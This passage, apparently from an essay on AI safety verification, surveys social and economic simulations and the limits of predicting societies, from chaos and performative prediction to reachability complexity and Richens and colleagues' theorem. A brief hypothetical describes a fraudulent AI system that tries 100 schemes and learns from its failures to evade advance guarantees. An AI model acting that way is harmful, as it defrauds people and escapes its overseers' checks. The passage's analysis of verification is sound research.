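A modeller can also let a language model decide how much households work and spend, as in EconAgent, instead of writing a formula. Such households could respond to news of a tax rise before it takes effect, which households using an AR(1) model cannot.

So far the evidence is mostly about whether simulated economies reproduce familiar patterns. EconAgent's match with Okun's law proves little, because Itkin got the same match from agents that chose at random. Han and colleagues say that economic models that keep correcting themselves against real data are still "largely unrealized". They also report that language models show systematic biases in some financial decisions and act more rationally in others. They conclude that describing a character in a prompt is no substitute for testing its behaviour.

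Forecasts of past years cannot establish how well a simulated economy predicts a real one, because the language model's training data may include the outcome. Prompting the model as if it were 2019 does not remove information about the pandemic from its training. A fair test would compare forecasts published before the outcome with forecasts from an AR(1) rule, ideally for several countries and years.

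### From average errors to rare disasters

Before an AI system gives financial advice to millions of people, a safety verifier needs to know how likely the advice is to cause a severe recession, even if nobody has taken such an action before. The average error of these models on ordinary forecasts is little evidence of how well they would estimate that risk.

Suppose two models forecast GDP equally well over ten years without a collapse, but one puts the annual chance of a collapse at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 1 in 50. The first model implies a 99% chance of ten years without a collapse, and the second implies 82%. The decade therefore favours the first model by a ratio of only 1.2 to 1, although the two estimates of annual risk differ by a factor of 20. The Austrian tests covered such a decade, between the 2008 crisis and the pandemic.

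Poledna and colleagues cite research showing that DSGE models with financial frictions, such as limits on borrowing, forecast better than models without them during financial distress, but worse in calm periods. A verifier that chose its model by average error over a calm decade would therefore tend to pick one without frictions, which would be less accurate when financial distress returned.

Averaging or excluding runs can also hide disasters. Averaging 500 runs is sensible for a central forecast, but it hides a collapse in any single run. Jaraiz excludes runs that end in runaway inflation or mass bankruptcy, up to 8% of the total, because they look like failures of the simulation. Some may be, but a verifier would have to examine each one before discarding it.

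The random shocks may be too mild. The Austrian model draws them from normal distributions, which almost never produce extreme events. From 1970 to 2019, the standard deviation of quarterly growth in UK household consumption was about 1%. In the second quarter of 2020, consumption was 25% below its level at the end of 2019. A normal distribution fitted to the earlier data would give a fall that large a probability of almost zero. Pichler and colleagues could forecast the recession only because they put the shock into the model themselves.

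A verifier could do the same with an AI system's proposed action, and ask how bad the results might be under many assumptions instead of estimating a probability. Pichler and colleagues tried 30 combinations of shocks and production rules for the British lockdown, and the predicted fall in output ranged from a little over 10% to about 50%. Under a specification that forbade any fall greater than 40%, 28 combinations would have passed and two would have failed. A forecaster could reasonably dismiss those two as unrealistic, and the outcome later confirmed that they were. But a verifier would have had to rule them out before the lockdown began, and would also have needed some reason to believe that the 30 combinations included the worst that could happen.

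## What have simulations of politics and whole societies achieved?

Political simulations have been better at explaining how events could happen than at forecasting them. Revolutions in the same country may be decades apart, so people who model them get new data far less often than economic modellers, who get new figures for output and prices every quarter.

### A model of rebellion

Epstein (2002), in *Modeling civil violence*, wanted to know how a rebellion can break out suddenly in a country that looks calm. His simulation puts about 1,100 agents and a smaller number of police officers on a grid of 40 by 40 squares. Each agent suffers a level of hardship H, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and all agents consider the government equally legitimate, at a level L between 0 and 1. An agent's grievance is

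G = H × (1 − L).

An angry agent also considers the risk of arrest. If it can see C police officers and A rebels, counting itself as one, it estimates the probability of arrest as

P = 1 − exp(−k × C / A).

Epstein sets k to 2.3, so a lone rebel facing one officer expects a 90% chance of arrest. Agents also differ in their aversion to risk, R, which is again random between 0 and 1. An agent rebels if

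G − R × P > T,

where the threshold T is 0.1. Agents and police move around at random, and each officer arrests one of the rebels in sight.

Suppose L is 0.5 and an agent has H = 0.8 and R = 0.5. Its grievance is 0.4. If it sees one officer and no other rebels, R × P is 0.45, which is more than its grievance, so it stays quiet. If four other people are already rebelling, the estimated chance of arrest drops to 37% and R × P to 0.18. Its grievance now exceeds R × P by 0.22, so it joins in. Each person who joins makes it safer for the next, so a chance gathering of angry people in a place with few police can set off a large outbreak. Epstein uses this to explain why repressive governments ban assemblies and impose curfews.

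In the same model, no large rebellion followed when Epstein reduced legitimacy from 0.9 to 0.2 by about one percentage point at a time, but one broke out when he cut it from 0.9 to 0.7 in a single step. At a legitimacy of 0.9, nobody's grievance can exceed the threshold of 0.1, so nobody rebels. At 0.89, only 9% of agents have a grievance above the threshold, and of those only the ones with almost no fear of arrest rebel, so the police can arrest them one at a time. The sudden drop to 0.7 puts two-thirds of the population above the threshold at once. However, arrested rebels never leave prison in either run, so the slow decline permanently removes the most rebellious people. The result might be different with short prison sentences.

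A second version of the model has two ethnic groups whose members can kill each other. Legitimacy here means how far each group accepts the other's right to exist. With legitimacy at 0.8 and no peacekeepers, one group wiped out the other in all 30 runs. Larger peacekeeping forces delayed this on average, but some runs ended quickly in genocide even with a very large force.

Epstein never fitted the model to a real country. He did not try to measure hardship or legitimacy or to reconstruct a particular revolt, and he left out leaders and organisations. He illustrates the mechanism with the crowds of Petrograd in February 1917, but soldiers of the city's garrison joined that revolution, whereas the model's police cannot change sides. The model shows that a few simple rules are enough to produce sudden revolt, but not that these rules caused any actual revolt, and it cannot predict when the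 next one will happen.

Fonoberova and colleagues later extended the model and validated it against crime data from 5,660 US cities, according to *An agent-based model of urban insurgence*. However, crime is far more common than revolution and may have different causes. *A dynamic model of nonviolent resistance strategy* adds peer pressure and lets legitimacy change during the run. *Understanding the Dynamics of Violent Political Revolutions in an Agent-Based Framework* describes a related model by Braha that reproduces the distribution of real episodes of unrest. A model that matches how often outbreaks of each size occur may still be unable to predict where the next one will happen.

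### Forecasting deaths in war

Researchers in Uppsala and Oslo run the Violence Early Warning System (VIEWS) to forecast where and when people will die in armed conflict. It uses statistics and machine learning rather than simulated people. The researchers have also organised two competitions that show how hard such forecasting is.

In the first, teams predicted how the number of deaths would change. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that on common measures most models did worse than a baseline that always predicted no change. The baseline is hard to beat because 87% of country-months in the data have no deaths, and for squares of land about 55 kilometres wide the figure is 99%. "No change" is exactly right whenever a peaceful place stays peaceful, but it misses the start of every war, when a warning would be most useful. The more sophisticated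 models often missed new wars too.

In the second competition, thirteen teams submitted 24 models to forecast the deaths in each month from July 2024 to June 2025, giving probabilities instead of a single number. They had to submit their forecasts before the period began, and the organisers stored them until the outcomes were known (*Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models*, 2024). So no model could have learned the answers from its training data. Some entries were very simple. One uses a country's recent monthly death counts as the range of possible outcomes, so it cannot predict a change of trend.

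Probabilities matter because an average can hide the risk of a rare but deadly outbreak of violence. Suppose a peaceful country has a 1% chance each month of an outbreak that kills 120 people. Its expected number of deaths is 1.2 a month, the same as in a country with a 60% chance of two deaths. A forecast that gives the whole distribution distinguishes the two cases.

Even then, the warning barely improves a forecast's score on the usual measures. One team tuned its model with the continuous ranked probability score, where lower is better. This score is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two random draws from the forecast. In the peaceful country, a forecaster who correctly gives a 1% chance of 120 deaths scores 1.188 on average, while one who always predicts peace scores 1.2. Knowing the true risk improves the score by only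 1%, and it would take many years of data to demonstrate the difference. Hegre and colleagues propose using several measures, since different users need different things from a forecast. A safety verifier would care most about the rare outbreak.

### Predicting individual lives

Social scientists ran a similar test on individual families, called the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020. It used data from a long-running study of American children and their parents. The 160 teams received data from earlier stages of the study and predicted six outcomes that the organisers had withheld from a later stage, including whether a parent would be laid off and whether the family would be evicted. Their methods ranged from models based on social theory to machine learning with a very large number of variables. The best predictions were poor, and only slightly better than those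 of a simple statistical model with a few predictors.

*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that the scores are hard to compare across outcomes because some outcomes are much rarer than others. About 6% of families in the training data were evicted, so predicting "no eviction" for everyone is right about 94% of the time but identifies no family at risk. The official score, R², instead measures how much a model improves on giving every family the same 6% risk. Suppose a model correctly gives a tenth of the families a 24% risk and the rest a 4% risk. Its R² is only about 0.06, even though the first group's risk is six times that of the others. A charity could use this model to decide whom to help first, but not to predict what will happen to a particular family.

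Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families at length to find out why life outcomes are so hard to predict (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). Errors about individual families may cancel out in a model of a whole population, but in a model of politics an error about one person may not, because that person may decide whether a country goes to war.

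### Artificial societies with known rules

When a forecast about a real society fails, researchers can't look up the true causes to see what they missed. DARPA's Ground Truth programme avoided this problem by having researchers study artificial societies. DARPA (2017) announced that the organisers would create all the causal rules, so they could check how many the researchers found.

*The Ground Truth program* (Naugle, Russell and colleagues, 2022) describes how four teams each built a simulated world. The worlds covered city life, financial governance, disaster response and geopolitical conflict. The city had 10,000 agents who commuted, ate and slept. In another world, described in *Groups governance and greed* (Rager, 2021), individuals, groups and the whole society influence one another. Separate research teams could request surveys and run experiments in these worlds, but they communicated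 with the builders only through an evaluation team, which made sure nobody revealed the worlds' rules.

The researchers had to explain each world, predict its future and prescribe actions to reach a stated goal. They did this three times over 21 months. To explain a world, they drew a diagram of its variables with an arrow wherever one variable helped to determine another. If a world has 100 such links and a team reports 50, of which 15 are real, the team has found 15% of the links and 30% of its claims are correct.

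*What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?* (Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues, 2022) reports the results. The table shows the last round for the two teams that took every test, one led by the University of Chicago and the other by Johns Hopkins University. Each cell lists Chicago's score first.

| Simulated world | True links found | Claimed links that were real | Predictions within the acceptable range | Prescriptions within the acceptable range |
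|---|---|---|---|---|
| City life | 17%, 15% | 19%, 26% | 32%, 28% | 100%, 100% |
| Financial governance | 15%, 15% | 34%, 28% | 50%, 75% | 33%, 83% |
| Disaster response | 7%, 16% | 13%, 18% | 44%, 31% | 83%, 66% |
| Geopolitical conflict | 11%, 13% | 2%, 9% | Not scored | Not scored |

Neither team found more than 17% of the links in any world in this round, and most of the links they reported did not exist. The organisers had by then relaxed the first round's limits on how many agents the researchers could survey. Those limits imitated a real budget, but the organisers eased them because the researchers found them very frustrating. By the last round, the organisers gave the researchers all the observable data for the prediction and prescription tests.

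More data did not reliably improve the results. In the first round, a third team, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, applied its methods both to the data the other teams had collected and to everything the simulations had produced. In the disaster world, using the complete data raised the share of true links the team found from about 15% to 26%. In the financial world, the team found 3% and 5% of the true links with the two smaller datasets, but 2% with the complete data. Across the programme, Naugle and colleagues found no significant relationship between the amount of data a team collected and its scores, though with so few teams and worlds they could have detected only a strong one.

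The most surprising result is that, in the city, both teams' recommendations were always within the acceptable range, although the teams had missed more than four-fifths of the links and got most of their predictions wrong. The tests differ in difficulty, and a prescription could earn credit for moving an outcome in the right direction or part of the way to a target. Finding an action that helps seems to be easier than understanding the society. That is encouraging for a government that wants to reduce unemployment a little. A verifier has a harder job, because it has to rule out harmful side effects, which could come through any of the links the researchers missed.

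The test may have been unfair to social science in some ways. The researchers had only two or three months for each task, in worlds nobody had studied before, and the city had deliberately alien features. An economist who studies France can draw on a lifetime of living among people and two centuries of other people's work. But these worlds had far fewer people than France, and probably much simpler rules. Naugle and colleagues say nobody has yet shown whether a method that does well in a simulation will do equally well in a real society.

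The programme was also fairly expensive for a test of methods. The Johns Hopkins team's contract alone was worth $3.7 million, according to Intelligence Community News' *APL wins DARPA contract to uncover hidden ground truth in social phenomena*. *Does big data serve policy?* (Graziul, 2022) draws lessons from taking part in the programme and concludes that, to be useful to policymakers, social science would have to tolerate more failure and uncertainty than current institutions support.

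### Attempts to model everything

Some projects have aimed to model the whole world. The most literal was the Sentient World Simulation, which Alok Chaturvedi of Purdue University developed with the US military's Joint Forces Command. Its concept paper, *Sentient World Simulation (SWS)* (2006), proposes "a synthetic mirror of the real world" that would run continuously and update itself from news reports, opinion polls and economic statistics. Users would be able to copy the simulation at any date, test different actions in the copies and compare the results. A safety verifier would want to test an AI system's proposed actions in much the same way.

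The team built a prototype around SEAS, an existing agent-based simulator, and used it in Urban Resolve 2015, a military exercise set in a simulated city. The exercise ran eight copies of SEAS at once, mostly to compare plans. The simulated population's opinion of one side determined how willing people were to give that side information, which a separate intelligence simulation then used. A 2007 news article reposted in LittleSis' *Influenced by Synthetic Environment for Analysis and Simulation (SEAS)* says that SEAS covered 62 countries at the time, with one agent for every 100 people, though Chaturvedi wanted one for every person on Earth.

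Simulating that many agents was feasible, as Parker and Epstein's global epidemic model soon showed. Finding the right rules was harder. The concept paper proposed combining rival theories in one simulation and constantly correcting them with new data. But data on current opinion only keep the simulation's starting point up to date, and do not show how people will react to something that has never happened to them. The paper lists uses in training, planning and psychological operations, but reports no comparison of a forecast with later events. The Pentagon closed Joint Forces Command in 2011.

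FuturICT, a European proposal, had similar ambitions for civilian use. Its main component, the "Living Earth Simulator", would model social, economic and environmental systems together to help governments anticipate crises. FuturICT competed for one of the European Union's flagship research grants, worth about €1 billion over ten years, but in January 2013 the European Commission chose projects on graphene and the human brain instead. The Commission made this choice before anyone could test the simulator, so the rejection is little evidence of whether such a model is possible.

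The Gaia Network is a proposal to pursue the goals of Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture with many small causal models, linked like pages on the web, instead of a single simulation. Each model would describe one thing, such as a particular farm, and the people who know that thing best would maintain the model. There could be several models of the same farm, and users would choose the one that predicted best. A shared protocol would pass information between models, so that a soil model fitted on one farm could improve the forecasts for neighbouring farms.

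Digital Gaia, a company, built a prototype in 2023 and tried it on farming and conservation projects in Colombia. The prototype combined satellite images with the projects' own reports to estimate the health of the land and recommend improvements. It left out the payment system and the models of whom to trust that a large network would need, and the company lacked the money to turn it into a finished product. One reader of the proposal could not think of a concrete case in which somebody building such a tool would need the network. The designers concede that joining would bring little or no advantage while the network is small.

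Local models are easier to check than a model of the whole world, and a mistake in one need not affect the others. The designers expect the network to become more accurate over time, as bad models are identified through new observations. This is plausible for farming, where forecasts can be checked at every harvest, but a model of how a government would behave in a nuclear crisis might never be tested. The network also lacks much of the formal rigour of Dalrymple's plan, at least at first, so a verifier could use it as evidence but could not derive a guarantee from it.

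### What is different about politics

Part of the difficulty in these projects is that there are few comparable political cases to learn from. Suppose that historians find 12 past crises that resemble a current one, and three of them led to war. The estimated risk of war is then 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 57%, even assuming that the 12 cases are alike. Simulating the crisis a million times would not narrow the interval, because every run would depend on assumptions drawn from the same 12 cases.

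Small groups also make many of the most important decisions, so individual differences do not average out. If each of a million voters independently has a 60% chance of supporting a proposal, it is practically certain to pass. In a committee of nine with the same individual odds, the proposal fails about 27% of the time. Real committee members also persuade and bargain with one another, so the modeller needs to know who they are and what they want from each other.

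People and governments may have good reasons to hide what they feel or plan. Epstein's agents conceal their anger when police are near, and a government that plans an attack conceals its preparations. Epstein suggests that a measure of tension could give warning of a revolt. He multiplies the average grievance by the share of people who are staying quiet, then divides by the average aversion to risk. In the simulation, tension rises before each outbreak. In a real dictatorship, a modeller would have to get these figures by asking people, who could go to prison for answering honestly.

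Finally, political actors can change the rules that a simulation treats as fixed. Suppose a party wins 4.8% of the vote where parties need 5% to enter parliament, so it gets no seats. If the outgoing parliament had lowered the threshold to 4%, the same votes would give the party several seats and perhaps the power to choose the next government. A simulation that assumes the old threshold could predict every vote correctly and still get the government wrong. Adam Russell, who managed Ground Truth at DARPA, included rules that are "sometimes adaptive and changing" among the reasons why causes in real societies are hard to establish. A modeller can let a simulated parliament change the election law, but then has to decide which other laws it may change and whether it may cancel the election.

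## Which limits would remain if computation were free?

If computation were free, a modeller could simulate every person separately with the best language model available and repeat the simulation as often as a verifier asked. Samples, archetypes and surrogates would be unnecessary. But the forecasts of wars and evictions would probably improve very little, because the forecasters lacked data and understanding rather than processor time.

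### Small errors that grow

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially until the resulting forecasts are unrelated. Suppose that a share x of the traders in a market follow the trend this week, and that next week's share is 4x(1 − x). Following the trend is profitable when few traders do it, so others join them, but it stops being profitable when nearly everybody does it, and they leave. The rule involves no chance, and the modeller knows it exactly. Yet if the share starts at 40.0%, it is about 30% after ten weeks, whereas if it starts at 40.1%, it is over 99%.

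If errors grow by a factor of e (about 2.72) every ten days, an error of ε becomes ε × e^(t/10) after t days. A forecast that starts with an error of 1% and is useless once the error reaches 100% lasts 46 days. Data a thousand times more precise would add 10 × ln 1000 ≈ 69 days, and another thousandfold improvement would add only another 69. Computers can't supply this precision, because it has to come from measurement. The error of a random survey shrinks with the square root of the number of people asked, so a thousandfold improvement requires a million times as many people. A survey of 10,000 people would have to grow to 10 billion, more than the world's population.

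The ten-day figure is only an illustration, and a whole society may have no single rate. Brock and Hommes's stock-market model becomes chaotic at some settings, but real markets may not be chaotic.

Dalrymple and colleagues' reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty works well for questions about frequencies. Nobody can forecast London's weather on a particular day three months ahead, but July will predictably be warmer than January. In the trading example, the share is above 90% in about a fifth of weeks in the long run, from almost any starting point. A verifier could use that figure without knowing which weeks those will be. But if the specification requires that the share never pass 90%, the market will eventually violate it, and better forecasts can't prevent that.

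### Chance and imitation

Chance can have a similar effect when people copy one another. Suppose two equally good songs have one download each, and every new listener downloads one with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. After 10,000 listeners, the first song's share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, because the first few choices influence all the later ones. If the listeners tossed coins instead, the luck of the early choices would average out, and the share would usually be between 49% and 51%.

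*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested this on 14,341 people, who could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight separate "worlds", where people could also see how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world.

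The eight worlds produced different hits. A song's market share differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the group that could not see the download counts. In a second experiment, the researchers strengthened the influence by listing the songs in order of popularity. Both the gap between hits and flops and the differences between worlds grew. Salganik and colleagues conclude that knowing more about the songs or the listeners could not remove this unpredictability. They expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets, which also have advertising and reviews.

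In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to separate forecast error due to chance from error due to ignorance. They first used 852 million Twitter posts to predict how many times users would share a link. Then they simulated posts spreading through a network of 7 million users. Because they had written the simulation's rules, they could give the forecaster perfect knowledge of who started each post and how contagious it was. They ran the simulation 8 billion times to see how much variation remained despite this knowledge. The table gives R², which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than predicting the average every time.

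| Setting | R² of the best forecast |
|---|---|
| Real Twitter, with all the available data | 0.42 to 0.48 |
| Simulation, perfect knowledge, all posts equally contagious | 0.93 |
| Simulation, perfect knowledge, contagiousness varies by 15% | 0.60 |
| Simulation, equally contagious posts, estimates of contagiousness off by 30% | Below 0.60 |

The third row is the most relevant here because that forecaster lacks neither knowledge nor computation. The forecast probably gets worse because a few posts are now more contagious than the rest, and their audiences are large and vary widely in size. The exact figures deserve less weight than the pattern because real sharing is more complicated than simulated sharing and R² is sensitive to a few extreme cases, as Martin and colleagues acknowledge.

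Colbaugh, Glass and Johnson (2013) are more optimistic in *Predictive Non-equilibrium Social Science*. They argue that standard methods predict badly partly because analysts use models designed to explain events and misjudge which features of social dynamics have predictive power. These mistakes could account for some of the gap between the real forecasts and the simulated ceiling, but correcting them wouldn't raise the ceiling. On Twitter, analysts are less likely to have overlooked a highly predictive feature, because a user's past success predicted almost as well as all the other features combined.

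Verifiers can accept a lot of chance, since they need the probability of a disaster rather than its date. In an earlier Twitter study that Martin and colleagues cite, predictions for individual posts had an R² of only 0.34, but the average predictions matched the actual averages almost perfectly. Some outcomes were also close to impossible in the music experiment, where the best songs never did very badly. Forecasts improve a great deal once a process is under way, because what is popular today tends to be popular tomorrow. A monitor could use such early signs to stop an AI system, but a verifier has to decide before they appear.

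### Different rules with the same history

Different rules can produce the same history but imply different outcomes after a new intervention. Modellers call this equifinality. Suppose that a bank's customers have been very worried in half of all weeks, that withdrawals have been heavy in half of all weeks, and that the two have matched 90% of the time. Worry may cause withdrawals, or withdrawals may cause worry because people see the queues. Both explanations predict the same records, with worry and withdrawals both high in 45% of weeks, both low in 45%, and mismatched in 10%.

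An AI system might propose a reassuring message that would keep worry low every week. The message would reduce heavy withdrawals from 50% of weeks to 10% if worry causes withdrawals, but would leave them at 50% if withdrawals cause worry. Even a million years of the same weekly records would not show which causes which. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that almost any such pattern between two simultaneous variables fits either causal direction.

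Free computation would let the modeller find more behavioural rules that fit the data. This would show how widely the rules' predictions differ, but not which rules are right. Simulated economies already have this problem. Two models of Austria with very different unemployment benefits both forecast ordinary years reasonably well, but their predictions for a cut in benefits could easily differ.

The best remedy is an experiment. The bank could send the message to customers of a few randomly chosen branches and compare their withdrawals with everyone else's. Daily records might also help, if worry always rises first. But a government can't try out a financial collapse, and some laws apply to everyone at once. In such cases the modeller can keep every rule that fits the data and test the action against all of them, but this works only if the right rule is among them.

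### When people react to the model

A rule that is correct today may stop holding when somebody acts on it. Suppose that unemployment is 5% minus the difference between actual and expected inflation. For years people expect inflation of 2%, and it varies between 1% and 3%, so unemployment varies between 6% and 4%. An analyst concludes that each extra point of inflation lowers unemployment by a point. The government raises inflation to 5% permanently, hoping to reduce unemployment to 2%. People soon expect 5% inflation, the difference disappears, and unemployment returns to 5%.

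This is the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas set out in 1976. The usual reply is to model expectations. In the example, an analyst who had included expected inflation would have given the government the right answer. But the modeller then needs a theory of how people form expectations, and people may learn to form them differently.

Publishing a forecast can have the same effect as changing a policy. Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction. Suppose that announcing a forecast p, the share of customers who will withdraw their savings, makes the true share 0.1 + 0.5p. If the forecaster announces 10%, then 15% withdraw. An announcement of 15% makes it 17.5%. Each correction halves the remaining error, and the forecasts approach 20%, the solution of

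p = 0.1 + 0.5p.

A forecast of 20% is self-consistent, because announcing it makes it true.

Some reactions to a forecast make every possible forecast wrong. Suppose the government rescues the bank whenever 30% or more of customers are forecast to withdraw their money, and that 10% withdraw if there is a rescue and 40% if there isn't. A forecast below 30% is then too low, because no rescue comes and 40% withdraw, while a forecast of 30% or more is too high, because the rescue happens and only 10% do. This is possible only because the true share jumps when the forecast reaches 30%. If it changed smoothly with the forecast, its curve would have to cross the line on which the two are equal, and the forecaster could announce the value at that point.

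The forecaster can get round the jump by announcing "10% with a rescue, 40% without", which is correct whatever the government does. Keeping the forecast secret also works, as long as nobody can guess it from what the bank or the government does next.

There can also be more than one forecast that comes true once people react to it. If 5% of customers withdraw after any forecast below 50%, and 90% withdraw after any higher one, then 5% and 90% are both correct forecasts. A developer who rewarded a forecasting system only for accuracy would reward both equally, even though only the 5% forecast is harmless.

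The effect has also appeared in an experiment with an online music market, where researchers inverted the true popularity ranking and showed people the false figures. *Leading the Herd astray* reports that among 12,207 participants, the false popularity of most songs became real over time. The proposal for the Living Earth Simulator, *FuturICT* (2011), expressed the hope that with enough data on people's situations, modellers could work out in advance whether a prediction would fulfil itself, defeat itself or make no difference. To do this, they would need to know the rule by which people respond to predictions, and that rule can change.

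### When the society contains AI systems

AI systems now react alongside the people in the model, giving advice, trading and dealing with customers. Companies keep replacing these systems with new versions, so a simulation calibrated on last year's systems may describe a population that no longer exists. In the virtual towns of Akkil and colleagues, changing the language model alone changed the amount of crime.

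AI systems are easier to model than people in one respect. A company can run a copy of its system inside the simulation, and the copy will behave much as the original would in the same situation. But to cover the whole market, the modeller would need copies from every competitor, and new ones after each release.

Copying doesn't solve the problem if the systems consult the same world model. Suppose 60 AI advisers each have 5,000 customers who would follow advice to move £5,000 each out of the bank with £1 billion in cash. Each adviser checks its advice against the model, in which the other 59 do nothing, and finds that £25 million would leave the bank, which is harmless. All 60 therefore give the advice, and customers ask for £1.5 billion.

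To avoid this mistake, the model has to predict what the other advisers will do, which depends on the output they get from it. This is the self-consistency problem again, with 60 interdependent forecasts. It would be simpler to limit each adviser to moving a sixtieth of the bank's cash, about £17 million, so that together they could not empty the bank, whatever each one predicts. Someone would still have to enforce the limit on every company and leave room for customers who withdraw money without advice.

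### Questions that no general method can answer quickly

Verifiers often need to know whether a system can ever reach a forbidden state. Computer scientists study this reachability problem on networks where each node is on or off and updates by a fixed rule based on its neighbours' states. A node could be a person who does or does not believe a rumour. *Analysis problems for sequential dynamical systems and communicating state machines* treats such a network as a mathematical abstraction of a simulation.

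A network of n nodes, each on or off, has 2ⁿ possible states. If the rules involve no chance, a computer can run the network and check whether it reaches the forbidden state. This takes little memory, because the computer stores only the current state and a count of the steps, but it can take a very long time. For example, if 60 nodes start off and follow rules that make them count upwards in binary, they go through every other state before all of them are on. At a billion steps a second, this takes about 37 years with 60 nodes and about 39 billion years with 90.

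PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A PSPACE-complete problem belongs to this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for PSPACE-complete problems, but nobody has proved it.

*Complexity of reachability problems for finite discrete dynamical systems* (Barrett, Hunt and colleagues, 2006) shows that reachability in networks like these is PSPACE-complete. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Synchronous Dynamical Systems* (2023) proves that this holds even when each node depends on at most three others and the network is almost a tree. Short contact lists therefore don't make reachability easy to decide, although they save much computation within each step of a simulation.

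Unlimited computation would remove this obstacle, because the program could run for as long as it needed. But it would not be enough for every system whose state consists of real numbers, such as exact prices. Reachability is undecidable in general for these systems, so no program, however long it runs, can correctly determine in every case whether a system reaches its target. *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (Blanc, 2026) explains that such a system can be designed to imitate a computer, so that it reaches the target exactly when the computer's program stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can determine for every program whether it will stop.

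All these results concern methods that must work for every possible system, including ones designed to be difficult. Many useful questions are much easier. If a question covers a fixed number of steps and each step is quick to compute, running the simulation answers it. A year of hourly steps, for example, is only 8,760 steps. Blanc also describes how reachability becomes decidable for robust systems, where arbitrarily small disturbances do not change what the system can reach, though the computation may still be slow.

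The difficulty also depends on the form of the rules. Rosenkrantz, Marathe and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Phase Space Properties of Synchronous Dynamical Systems*, studied rules that check their inputs in order of priority and stop at the first decisive one. Dia might check first whether she is ill and then whether her office is closed, staying at home if either is true and going out otherwise. They found fast methods for answering some questions about networks with such rules and proved other questions intractable. *Predictive Analysis for Social Processes I* (2009) goes further and promises a practical way to decide reachability for social dynamics, with case studies on epidemics, online markets and protests. Success with those models would be consistent with the hardness results, which allow for any number of easy cases.

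A short time limit helps less when the model leaves people's choices open. A hundred people who each decide whether to go out on each of ten days can behave in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, and no computer could try them all. The verifier may not need to, because if extra contact can only spread a disease further, it is enough to check the case where everybody goes out every day.

### Does a capable planner show that a good model is possible?

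Dalrymple and colleagues argued informally that a seriously dangerous AI system would have to predict the world well, so an accurate enough world model must be possible. Richens and colleagues have since proved a version of the first claim. They show that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps must have learned a model of its environment, and that an outsider can recover this model from the agent's choices alone.

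The method relies on either-or goals. Suppose an agent can send people reminders to pay a bill, and an outsider wants to know how often a reminder works. The outsider asks the agent either to press a red button and then have at most k of its next 100 reminders succeed, or to press a blue button and then have more than k succeed. A competent agent presses the button for the likelier result. If it switches from blue to red as k rises to about 30, reminders work about 30% of the time. The agent never has to state a probability or show how it reasons.

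Let P be the true probability of some change in the environment, n the largest number of sub-goals in a row that the agent can handle, and δ its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. The error of the recovered probability is then at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 7 percentage points. This bound shrinks as the agent becomes more capable, so the most dangerous planners should also be the most informative. Richens and colleagues suggest using the recovered models for safety. They tested the recovery method in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where it worked well on average even though the agent failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or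 cannot observe everything.

This supports the argument, but the guarantee is weakest for rare events. If P is 1 in 1,000 and the other numbers stay the same, the error can be almost 5 in 1,000, so the recovered model's estimate might be zero. Reducing the error to a tenth of P would require an agent that could handle about 222,000 sub-goals in a row. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can be competent without learning improbable changes, and most disasters are improbable changes.

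The assumptions also fit a society badly. The environment must have a finite number of states and rules that never change, which excludes the reactions that Lucas described. Every state must also be reachable from every other, but the harms that a safety specification most needs to prevent, such as deaths, are irreversible. Cifuentes keeps all three assumptions.

As the bank run showed, a system can also do harm without planning it. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results need not contain a model. A system that always recommends the post a user is most likely to click next could be such an agent, and it might still change what millions of people believe.

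Feedback lets an agent that plans get by with a poor model. Somebody crossing a busy station can watch the crowd and step aside without forecasting its movements. Suppose a fraudulent AI system has 100 schemes, each with an independent 5% chance of working, and can drop the ones that fail. The probability that at least one works is 99.4% (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), although the system cannot predict which. Richens and colleagues expect agents to need this kind of learning while acting wherever the environment is too hard to model in advance.

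A guarantee has to cover all 100 schemes before the fraudulent system tries any of them, while the system can learn from the 95 or so that fail.

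## Can anything be proved about a model that contains people?

A verifier can prove that an outcome is safe without predicting what anybody will do, as long as the outcome is safe for everything the people in the model can do. The proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues to model people by nondeterminism relies on this, as did the bound on Dia's outbreak. With many people, the verifier has to cover every combination of their behaviours, and a behaviour can involve chance, such as going out with a probability of 30%.

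The hard part is choosing a set of behaviours for each person that is wide enough to include everything that person might do, but narrow enough that we can still prove something useful about the model.

### A bank with 1,000 depositors

A bank has 1,000 depositors who have each deposited one unit of money. It keeps 150 units in cash and has lent out the rest. The specification requires the bank to pay everyone who asks for money today, up to any withdrawal limit in its rules.

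The most cautious model lets every depositor withdraw any amount up to the whole deposit. Up to 1,000 units could leave even if an AI adviser said nothing, so the bank's survival can't be guaranteed. The model is sound but useless, because a verifier would have to reject every action, including silence. Ammann suggests specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. That would not help here, because the model also allows depositors to stay calm if the adviser is silent and panic if it speaks.

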